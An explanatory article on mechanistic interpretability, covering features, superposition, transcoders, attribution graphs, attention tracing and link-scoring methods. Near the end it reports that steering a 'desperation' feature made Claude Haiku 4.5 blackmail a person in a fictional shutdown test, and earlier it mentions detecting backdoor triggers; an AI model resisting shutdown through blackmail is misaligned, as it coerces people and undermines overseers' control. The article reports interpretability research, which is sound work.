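# How features in neural networks connect into circuits, and how planning circuits arise

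## What are features, and when do they count as a circuit?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each word that might come next. Engineers write the training procedure, which sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model computes. Nobody can tell from looking at these numbers how the model gets from a question to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out. Its two basic ideas are the feature, a pattern of internal activity that tends to stand for one concept, and the circuit, a set of features or other components whose connections together produce some behaviour.

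### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and the easiest way to understand their design is to follow one prompt through a model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small 18-layer model the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the model put 65% of its probability on "basketball".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In small models the list may have a few hundred entries, in large ones tens of thousands. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. If $h_\ell$ is the stream at one token after layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

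$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where the last two terms are what the layer's attention heads and its MLP add. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it ("write") and pick up from it ("read").

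Attention heads move information between tokens. The prompt ends in "of", a word that has nothing to do with basketball, so heads have to bring over whatever the model has computed at "Jordan". A head at "of" assigns a weight to each token up to that point, mixes information from their streams according to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at "of". One set of matrices determines where the head attends and another determines what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. Anything the model computes at one token is therefore available at every token after it, which is how a word chosen early could affect text written much later.

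The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's stream separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. At "Jordan", an attention head can copy over the information that the previous word was "Michael", and the MLPs can then add facts about Michael Jordan that neither name provides by itself.

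After the last layer, the model converts the stream at "of" into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Because the stream is a sum, each component's direct contribution to the score for "basketball" is a separate term. Elhage and colleagues found that even the route that skips every layer helps to encode which words commonly follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

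### Why single neurons mislead

Some neurons track one recognisable thing, but many don't, which makes neurons less natural units of study than they look. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it as strongly as possible show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny bonnets, so it is responding to each of these rather than to a subtle property that cats and cars share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make weights hard to interpret, because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

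The usual explanation is superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are *nearly* at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, if some interference between them is acceptable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in tiny networks, one of which had to store five features in two dimensions.

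Five features can be represented by arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. A feature's score is how far the sum of the active features' arrows points along its own arrow. If one feature is active, it scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.31 and the other two score −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative scores and a modest threshold removes the 0.31s, leaving only the active feature. But if only the two neighbours of a third feature are active, they score 0.19 each, while the third scores 0.62 despite being inactive.

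So the scheme depends on sparsity: only a few features can be active on any one input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing dimensions, while frequent ones may need their own directions. Olah and colleagues had seen something like this in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron dedicated to cars, and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. This causes little interference as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

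Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Some researchers also still use neurons as units, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

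### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions that cut across neurons, researchers need a way of finding the directions. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a short sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a feature's direction, which is fixed after training, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is on this input. There are far more features than dimensions, but a penalty during training pushes nearly all the $f_i(x)$ to zero, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each vector from a handful of features. The autoencoder learns these features without being given any concepts, and a researcher names a feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

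The result is a useful but imperfect approximation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained autoencoders with 64 features per dimension on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and still left between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the features stay the same when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start. A feature for words starting with S may also fail to activate on "short" because a more specific "short" feature has absorbed part of its direction. It is therefore safer to treat a dictionary of features as one of several workable decompositions than as the set of features the model itself uses.

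An autoencoder also describes only a state, not how an MLP turned one state into the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of why this is difficult to work out. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP matters for activating some feature after it. No test on a single input can show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always would. The answer depends on an unmanageable number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

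Their solution is the transcoder, which learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input using a few active features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. These two vectors make it possible to calculate the links between features.

Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of Pythia-410M, shuffled them, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features, and could not interpret 1 transcoder feature and 4 autoencoder features. The sample is small and the judges had built the method, so the results support only the claim that transcoder features are about as interpretable as autoencoder features.

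Ameisen and colleagues later used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A concept that persists through ten layers therefore doesn't need a separate feature at each layer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

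### Features for inputs, concepts and outputs

What makes a feature fire and what it does next are separate matters, and a good label needs to take account of both.

Input features fire on particular tokens or closely related ones, and are common in early layers. Dunefsky and colleagues found one in the small model GPT-2 by calculating which vocabulary items would activate it most. The top items were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish. Input features can be very specific. Ameisen and colleagues found three that were active on the word "Digital", each responding to different capitalisation and contexts.

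Abstract features are common in the middle layers and harder to label. For example, given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku has active features for Texas, though the word isn't in the prompt.

Output features, which researchers label "say X", raise the probability of particular next tokens and are common in late layers. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feature. "Capital" features represent the concept of a capital, "say a capital" features make the model more likely to name some capital city, and "say Austin" features make it more likely to say "Austin" in particular.

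The boundaries are fuzzy, and people draw them by hand. In the Michael Jordan example, the group that Ameisen and colleagues labelled with the player's name includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy". But the distinction matters a lot in research on planning, where a stored representation of a later word shapes what the model writes before it. Ordinary next-word prediction explains a "say rabbit" feature that is active just before "rabbit", but not a "rabbit" feature that is active a whole line earlier, before any rabbit has been mentioned.

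### From features to circuits

Features form a circuit when the links between them perform a task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Tending to fire on the same text is not enough. Formally, a circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation, whose nodes are features or larger components and whose edges are the ways one affects another. Almost any subgraph fits that definition, so in practice researchers also test whether the circuit is sufficient, meaning the behaviour survives when they disable everything else, and necessary, meaning the behaviour fails when they disable the circuit. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary all at once.

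The idea came from work on image models. Olah and colleagues used the neurons of InceptionV1 as features and the network's weights as edges, and found they could interpret some of the weights directly. A neuron that detects a curve takes its input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The positive weights from a detector of the same orientation are laid out in the shape of the curve, and the weights from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative. Another circuit processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, then merges the pathways into neurons that fire for either direction.

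This approach was hard to apply to language models because their MLP neurons were so difficult to interpret. Elhage and colleagues left the MLPs out and studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers. They found induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". This takes two heads in successive layers. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token's residual stream, and the later head uses that information to attend to the token that followed the earlier "A". Other researchers later mapped circuits of heads in ordinary language models. But a whole head or MLP layer does many unrelated things, so it was often unclear from a diagram of these parts what information passed between them.

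Two papers from 2024 replaced the coarse parts with sparse features. Marks and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and found that fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because some of those nodes are error terms, which contain activity the autoencoders failed to explain, and removing the ones in the residual stream badly disrupts the model. In sentences like "The athlete that the managers like…", part of the circuit detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs in general. Another part uses features that detect the clause boundary to carry that information past "managers" to where the main verb belongs. Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits through the MLPs and separated what depends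 on the prompt from what the weights fix for every prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues' 2025 method maps the active features for one prompt at a time, and is based largely on the logic of Dunefsky and colleagues. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and these maps, several groups have since re-implemented the method, with tools for open models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Another approach, used in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), is to train the model itself to have few connections. Barez and colleagues say this produces much smaller circuits, but that training is unstable and it is unclear whether the approach will scale.

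### Four ways to test a claim about a model's insides

Marks and colleagues use two prompts that make a good test case, "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is", so $m$ is positive when "are" is more likely. Suppose a toy model has two numbers in its stream, $a$ and $b$, that are both +1 after a plural noun and −1 after a singular one. Its later layers compute $m = 3a$ and don't use $b$.

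A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's internal activity. A probe trained on $b$ will tell singular from plural every time, even though $b$ has no effect on what the model writes. The information is left over from an earlier step, and no later step uses it. A real probe can also mislead if it is flexible enough to learn the property by itself. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

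The other three tests interfere with the model while it runs. Ablation switches a component off, by setting it to zero or to its average value. Ablate $b$ and $m$ doesn't move; ablate $a$ and $m$ drops to 0, with "is" and "are" equally likely. Steering adds to a component or multiplies it. Ameisen and colleagues often multiply a feature's activity by −1, which here would turn the $a$ of "The teacher" from −1 to +1 and $m$ from −3 to +3. Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on another prompt:

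$$\text{effect} = m(\text{clean run, with } a \text{ taken from the other run}) - m(\text{clean run})$$

Copying $a$ from the run on "The teachers" into the run on "The teacher" has an effect of 6, while copying $b$ has an effect of 0. An advantage of patching over steering is that it uses a value the model really produces. Steering hard enough along some direction can change the output by a route the model never normally takes.

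Probes can still be useful. Barez and colleagues describe a study of models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in which a simple linear detector identified the triggered inputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC (a standard score for detectors) above 99%. That may be enough for an alarm, but it doesn't show what the model does with the signal. The same is true of a probe that can predict a poem's rhyme word from an earlier line.

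Interventions can also miss a component's role. If we change the toy model so that $m$ is 3 times the sign of $a + b$, ablating either $a$ or $b$ alone does nothing, because the other still has the right sign. Only ablating both brings $m$ to 0. Real models often have backup routes like this, so an ablation that has no effect is only weak evidence that the ablated component plays no part.

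## How does one feature activate another?

Researchers can use a transcoder's encoder and decoder vectors to calculate how strongly one feature raises or lowers another's activation, without running a separate experiment on each pair.

### Writing and reading

Ameisen and colleagues define their cross-layer transcoder with two equations. The first, the encoder, computes how active each feature in layer $\ell$ is:

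$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at one token, and each row of $W_{enc}^\ell$ is one feature's encoder vector. Multiplying the two gives each feature an input, which is large when the stream points the same way as that feature's encoder vector. JumpReLU then compares the input with a threshold that the transcoder learned for that feature. Barez and colleagues define JumpReLU so that an input above the threshold passes through unchanged and any other input becomes zero. With a threshold of 1.0, an input of 0.9 leaves the feature off, and an input of 1.1 gives it an activity of 1.1 (not 0.1).

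The second equation, the decoder, turns the active features into an estimate of the MLP's output:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The sum covers all layers up to $\ell$ because each feature has one decoder vector for its own layer and another for each later layer.

The links follow from combining the two equations. The stream at a late layer is the sum of everything that earlier layers added to it, and the decoder makes each MLP's contribution a sum over features. The late feature's input is a dot product with that stream. Because a dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, the input splits into terms, one for each earlier feature that contributed.

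Transcoders allow this split, unlike ordinary sparse autoencoders, and seem to lose little accuracy by doing so. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares matched transcoders and autoencoders at three depths of FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator, with separate pairs for its image and text streams. In all six comparisons, the transcoder was about as accurate as the autoencoder or slightly more accurate, for the same number of active features.

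### Adding up the edges

Call the earlier feature the source, $s$, and the later one the target, $t$. The link weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the change in the target's input for each unit of the source's activity. The edge weight is what the source actually contributes on a given prompt:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The target's input is the sum of its incoming edges, and its activity is that sum if it clears the threshold $\tau_t$:

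$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad a_t = \begin{cases} h_t & \text{if } h_t > \tau_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sum printed in *Circuit Tracing* omits $a_s$, but the surrounding text makes clear that the terms being added are the edges. Some edges come from the token's embedding, and others come from error terms, which hold whatever the transcoder did not reproduce.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers. The target's encoder vector is (1, 0), so it responds only to the first number, and its threshold is 1.0. A source with decoder vector (0.5, 1) and an activity of 4 adds (2, 4) to the stream, which raises the target's input by 2. The link weight is 0.5, so the edge weight is 4 × 0.5 = +2.0.

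Now add a second feature, an inhibitor, with decoder vector (−0.4, 0.3) and an activity of 2. It adds (−0.8, 0.6), so its edge to the target is −0.8. The total is 1.2, which is above the threshold, and the target's activity is 1.2. Changing either of the two earlier features gives the following:

| Change | Edge from source | Edge from inhibitor | Target's input | Target's activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
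| None | +2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Remove the inhibitor | +2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Halve the source | +1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Halving the source lowers the target's input by 1.0 but its activity by 1.2, because the input falls below the threshold and the target switches off. Everything downstream of the target then loses its contribution too. Edge weights give a feature's input exactly, but near a threshold they can poorly predict how much its output will change.

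### Why inhibition is easy to miss

Some inhibiting edges are easy to see. In the Michael Jordan example, features related to basketball have positive edges to the score for "basketball" and negative edges to the score for "football". The graph shows both sets of edges because it includes both scores.

Inhibition is harder to see when it is strong enough to turn the target off. If the inhibitor's activity in the worked example rises from 2 to 3, its edge becomes −1.2, the target's input drops to 0.8, and the target turns off. An attribution graph shows only the features that are active on the prompt, so it omits both the target and the inhibiting edge.

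Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. Features for familiar people suppress the model's "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, one needs to know why the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph for that prompt doesn't include them. The researchers worked around this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at every feature that was active on at least one of the two. This works if one already suspects which features were suppressed. But there are tens of millions of inactive features, and nobody has a good general way to find the ones that matter. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that a single ablation would switch on.

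### Three routes from source to target

A source feature can affect a target feature in three ways. The simplest is directly through the residual stream, where the source adds its vector at one layer and the target reads it at a later layer, at the same token. The worked example uses this route.

The second route goes through attention heads, and it is the only direct one between features at different tokens. A head carries the source's vector across, transformed by the head's fixed matrices and scaled by how much attention the later token pays to the earlier one. If $d_s$ is the source's decoder vector, $e_t$ the target's encoder vector, $O_hV_h$ the head's copying matrices and $\alpha_h$ the attention weight, the edge through a single head is

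$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, \alpha_h\, (e_t \cdot O_hV_h\, d_s)$$

If the source activity is 5, the attention weight is 0.6 and the term in brackets is 0.5, the edge is 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5. A signal can also pass through several heads in turn, in which case their attention weights multiply.

In the third route, the source feature increases the activation of an intermediate feature, which increases the activation of the target. An attribution graph shows this as a chain of edges, while the two direct routes add together into one edge. The Michael Jordan features affect the score for "basketball" both directly, through attention heads that carry part of the features' output to it, and indirectly, through the basketball features.

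The number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so researchers don't list them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a faster method, which places the target feature's encoder vector at the point where the feature reads the stream and runs the model's computation backwards from there. One backward pass gives the edges into that target from every earlier feature, and repeating it for each target gives the whole graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, which researchers prune to a readable number.

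### What freezing attention hides

This arithmetic works only if each link weight stays fixed while the activities change, but in a transformer the weights change too. How much a head attends from one token to another depends on the streams at both, so a source can change the attention weight that scales its own edge. The rescaling steps between layers, which the formulas above leave out, also depend on the stream.

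Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by recording the attention weights and rescaling factors on the prompt and treating them as constants. With the error terms included, a feature's incoming edges then sum exactly to its input on that prompt.

Because attention is held fixed, the graph leaves out every effect that works by changing where a head attends. Suppose that, in the example above, a feature at the later token raises the attention weight from 0.1 to 0.6. Without that feature, the edge would be 0.25 instead of 1.5. The feature therefore accounts for five-sixths of the edge, but the graph doesn't show its effect. The steering experiments that Ameisen and colleagues used to check their graphs couldn't reveal it either, because they also kept attention fixed. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that Marks, Dunefsky and their colleagues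 also treated attention as constant in their earlier feature circuits.

The omission matters little for some prompts but removes the whole explanation for others. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to the score for "Sally" at the end, which shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word appeared earlier. It doesn't show the interesting part, which is why the heads attended to that word and not to "visiting" or "sad". Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless for many prompts of this kind.

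### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supply much of the missing part. They start from how a head computes attention. For the token doing the attending (the query) and each token it might attend to (a key), the head computes a score, and a function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The score itself is a simple product:

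$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the streams at the two tokens and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. If each stream is approximately a sum of features, with activities $a_i$ at the query, $b_j$ at the key and directions $v_i$ and $v_j$, then multiplying out gives

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{terms for bias and error}$$

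Each term in the attention score comes from a pair of features, one at each token. If a query feature has activity 2, a key feature has activity 3, and the coefficient for that pair is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Researchers can sort the pairs by size to see which ones contributed most to the head's attention.

They also need to know which heads to look at. For this, Kamath and colleagues compute how much of each edge every head carries. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge can pass through a chain of heads. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge is then

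$$a_s\, a_t\, (v_t^{\top} O_hV_h\, v_s)\, \alpha_h$$

Because the graphs no longer use transcoders, their edges through MLPs are approximations that may hold only for inputs close to the prompt being studied.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads combine two fairly crude rules. They attend to any name, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The second rule depends on other heads that copy the information that this name belongs to an aunt. Those earlier heads are driven by "first name" features at "Sally" and "title preceding name" features at "Aunt". To test this account, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the selected heads use them to compute attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the heads. When they froze attention in the remaining heads,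 fewer than half as many interventions were enough, which suggests that later heads had been compensating for the ones that stopped attending.

A yes-or-no question about bananas shows more clearly what the old graphs lacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. Mostly the same features on "banana" contributed to the answer in both cases, but through different attention heads. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and "discordance heads" do so when they don't. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the attention score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, while pairing "red" with "banana"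 does the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side was enough to change the model's answer from yes to no. A graph with frozen attention would show edges from "banana" to different features in the two cases, without showing why they differ.

The method explains the score at a token but not how much attention the token receives, because softmax also takes the other tokens' scores into account. A high score at "Sally" draws little attention if another token scores much higher, and researchers have to inspect the other scores by hand. Information about word order can also enter the score from outside the stream. Single heads may also be the wrong unit of analysis. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a sparse replacement for an attention layer in which each feature could use a mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to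 one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by replacing a model's attention layers with many small, sparsely active units. Neuronpedia now generates public graphs that include these units for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Clicking on a unit shows the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to where it attends (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

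### Links that hold on every prompt

All of this concerns one prompt at a time. Part of each link, though, does not depend on the prompt. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, write the direct route through the stream as a product of two factors: the source's activity, which changes with the input, and the match between its decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, which never changes. The second factor is the virtual weight. In a cross-layer transcoder the source may write to several layers before the target reads, so its decoder vectors for those layers add up first:

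$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec}^{s,\ell},\; W_{enc}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

In the worked example, the virtual weight is 0.5 for every input. A table of all virtual weights would be something like a wiring diagram for the whole transcoder, at least for the direct route. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) charts links between a model's own heads and neurons. It distinguishes a map made from the weights, which covers every channel the weights permit, from an attribution graph, which covers the channels used on one prompt.

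A network's weights also link features that have no useful connection. The network described earlier stored five features in two dimensions, as arrows 72 degrees apart. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) shows that such a network can be viewed as a set of links between features. The network only needs to copy each feature to itself, which takes five links. But anything that writes along one arrow also writes partly along the others, so there are 25 links. The five useful links have a strength of 1, the ten between neighbours 0.31, and the ten between non-neighbours −0.81. The 20 links between different features, called interference weights, exist only because the five features share two dimensions.

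In a language model, millions of features share a few thousand dimensions, so almost every pair of features in different layers has a nonzero virtual weight. Some of these weights are large even though the two features are never active together. Training is unlikely to remove such weights because they never affect an output. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model linked it to features with no obvious connection to games.

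That kind of evidence doesn't rule out that the odd links do something nobody has understood. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, settled the question for one small case. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights, and measured how individual weights affected its predictions. After "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E". Yet the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse, but other routes through the model normally outweigh it.

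Removing the 70% of this model's links that least affect the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. But a weight's size alone is a bad way to choose which links to remove, since useful and harmful weights occur at every size. Large virtual weights can be meaningful. One feature for Chinese text, for example, had its largest weights to exactly the characters one would expect. Removing the interference has not so far produced a readable wiring diagram. In a sample of the weights, nearly half helped the model's predictions on average, which would leave tens of millions of useful links to interpret in a model with only one layer.

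### Weighting links by co-activation

Turner and colleagues' measurements are too expensive for a large model. A cheaper correction is to ask how often the two features are active together. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by the source's average contribution on tokens where the target is active. Ameisen and colleagues modified this so that tokens count for more when the target is strongly active, since weak activity is often hard to interpret. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. For a source $i$ and a target $j$,

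$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large set of tokens. The fraction is the source's average activity, weighted by the target's.

For example, suppose a target feature has an activity of 2 on ten tokens and 0 on all others. One source has a virtual weight of 0.9 but is never active on those ten tokens, so its fraction and TWERA are both 0 and the link drops out. A second source has a virtual weight of 0.3 and an activity of 4 on eight of the ten tokens. Its fraction is (8 × 2 × 4) / (10 × 2) = 3.2, and its TWERA is 0.96. When Ameisen and colleagues re-sorted the links of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of them made sense. A link with an "Ultimate frisbee" feature stayed near the top, and many unrelated links disappeared.

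TWERA can rank a weak link highly because its source is very active. In the same example, a third source with a virtual weight of only 0.05 and an activity of 20 on all ten tokens would have a TWERA of 1.0. It would outrank the second source, even though its virtual weight is only a sixth as large. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights got high TWERA scores in practice. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that this makes the scores depend on which texts one averages over. They prefer to keep only links whose virtual weights are statistical outliers, and then check that the tokens those links point to activate the feature.

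Inhibition is a problem for TWERA too. If one feature always switches another off, then $a_i a_j$ is always zero and so is the TWERA, however strong the link. Turner and colleagues found a feature in their small model that fires strongly on line breaks in code and only weakly on some other whitespace, though attention gives it about the same input on both. The difference comes from strong negative links from the other whitespace tokens. Since the feature is rarely active on those tokens, a score that relies on co-activation would tend to understate the links that best explain the difference. TWERA also covers only the direct route through the residual stream, so it leaves out everything that attention heads carry.

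*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) arrives at a similar score. It breaks a model's weight matrices into simple components and ranks the links between them by how much they are active together, multiplied by how well the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads. There is some evidence that better methods may exist. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses the toy setting of Olah, Turner and Conerly, where the intended links are known, to compare TWERA, raw virtual weights and simple co-activation with a method that learns which links to keep. The learned method separated useful links from interference most cleanly, and the others struggled. However, a toy network is much simpler than a language model, where learning a score for every link would take much more work.

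### Predicting whether steering will work

Despite its flaws, TWERA has a practical use. Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes directly, but two features can look the same by both measures and still do different things. Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe an example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026). A prompt asking for the colour of grass activates two features that both fire on "green" and promote green-related tokens. Steering one down changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while steering the other down has no effect.

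Their downstream links, sorted by TWERA, explain the difference. The feature that works leads to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other leads to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. Goel and colleagues then tested this second feature on a prompt where it should matter, one asking for the code for green. Steering it down changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

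To find out whether this generalises, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature changed the model's answer when steered down. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group, and scored each ranking from 0, if that feature came first, to 1, if it came last. A random order would score 0.5 on average.

| Information given about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
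|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Ranking with the usual descriptions was hardly better than guessing. Downstream links helped more than output tokens did, but the ranking was often wrong even with all the information available. With only ten groups, the exact sizes of these differences aren't very reliable, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

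They also used the links to choose between several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested these features in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant is about to be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one of the features had links to features that suggested acting on desperation, while the others linked to features for discussing it. Steering that feature up made the model blackmail the person, and steering the others had no effect.

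## How do groups of features carry out a computation?

An edge explains part of one feature's input, but an answer such as "Austin" or "95" depends on hundreds of active features. Researchers therefore need a way to find the groups of features that produced the answer and to check that the model relies on them. Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues described such a method in 2025. Two of their cases, a question about the capital of Texas and the sum 36 + 59, have become common tests, and other groups have repeated them in other models. The method worked in both cases, but it gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

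### From a full graph to a tested circuit

The procedure starts with the attribution graph for one prompt. Around a hundred features are active at each token, so the full graph is far too big to read. To shrink it, the researchers score every node by its influence on the output and discard the low-scoring ones.

A feature can matter a great deal without having a direct edge to the output, so the score has to cover indirect paths as well. Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge by its absolute value and then rescale, so that the edges into any node add up to 1. Call the resulting table $A$. Each entry is the share of one node's input that comes from another. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Multiplying $A$ by itself adds up all the two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths, and the total over all lengths is

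$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the matrix version of the rule that $x + x^2 + x^3 + \cdots = 1/(1-x) - 1$ for a number between 0 and 1. A node's influence is its entry in $B$ for the output token, or an average weighted by probability if the graph includes several output tokens.

Here is a small example for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with invented numbers:

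| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | 0.5 "say Austin", 0.3 Texas, 0.2 "say a capital" |
| "Say Austin" | 0.6 Texas, 0.2 "say a capital", 0.2 Dallas |
| Texas | 0.8 Dallas, 0.2 "state" |

Dallas has no direct edge to the output, but three paths lead there. The path through Texas alone has a strength of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The path through Texas and then "say Austin" has 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, and the one through "say Austin" alone has 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The influence of Dallas is therefore 0.58, almost as much as the 0.60 of Texas. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that strongly lowers the output scores as high as one that raises it equally strongly. Researchers have to check the signed edges to see whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

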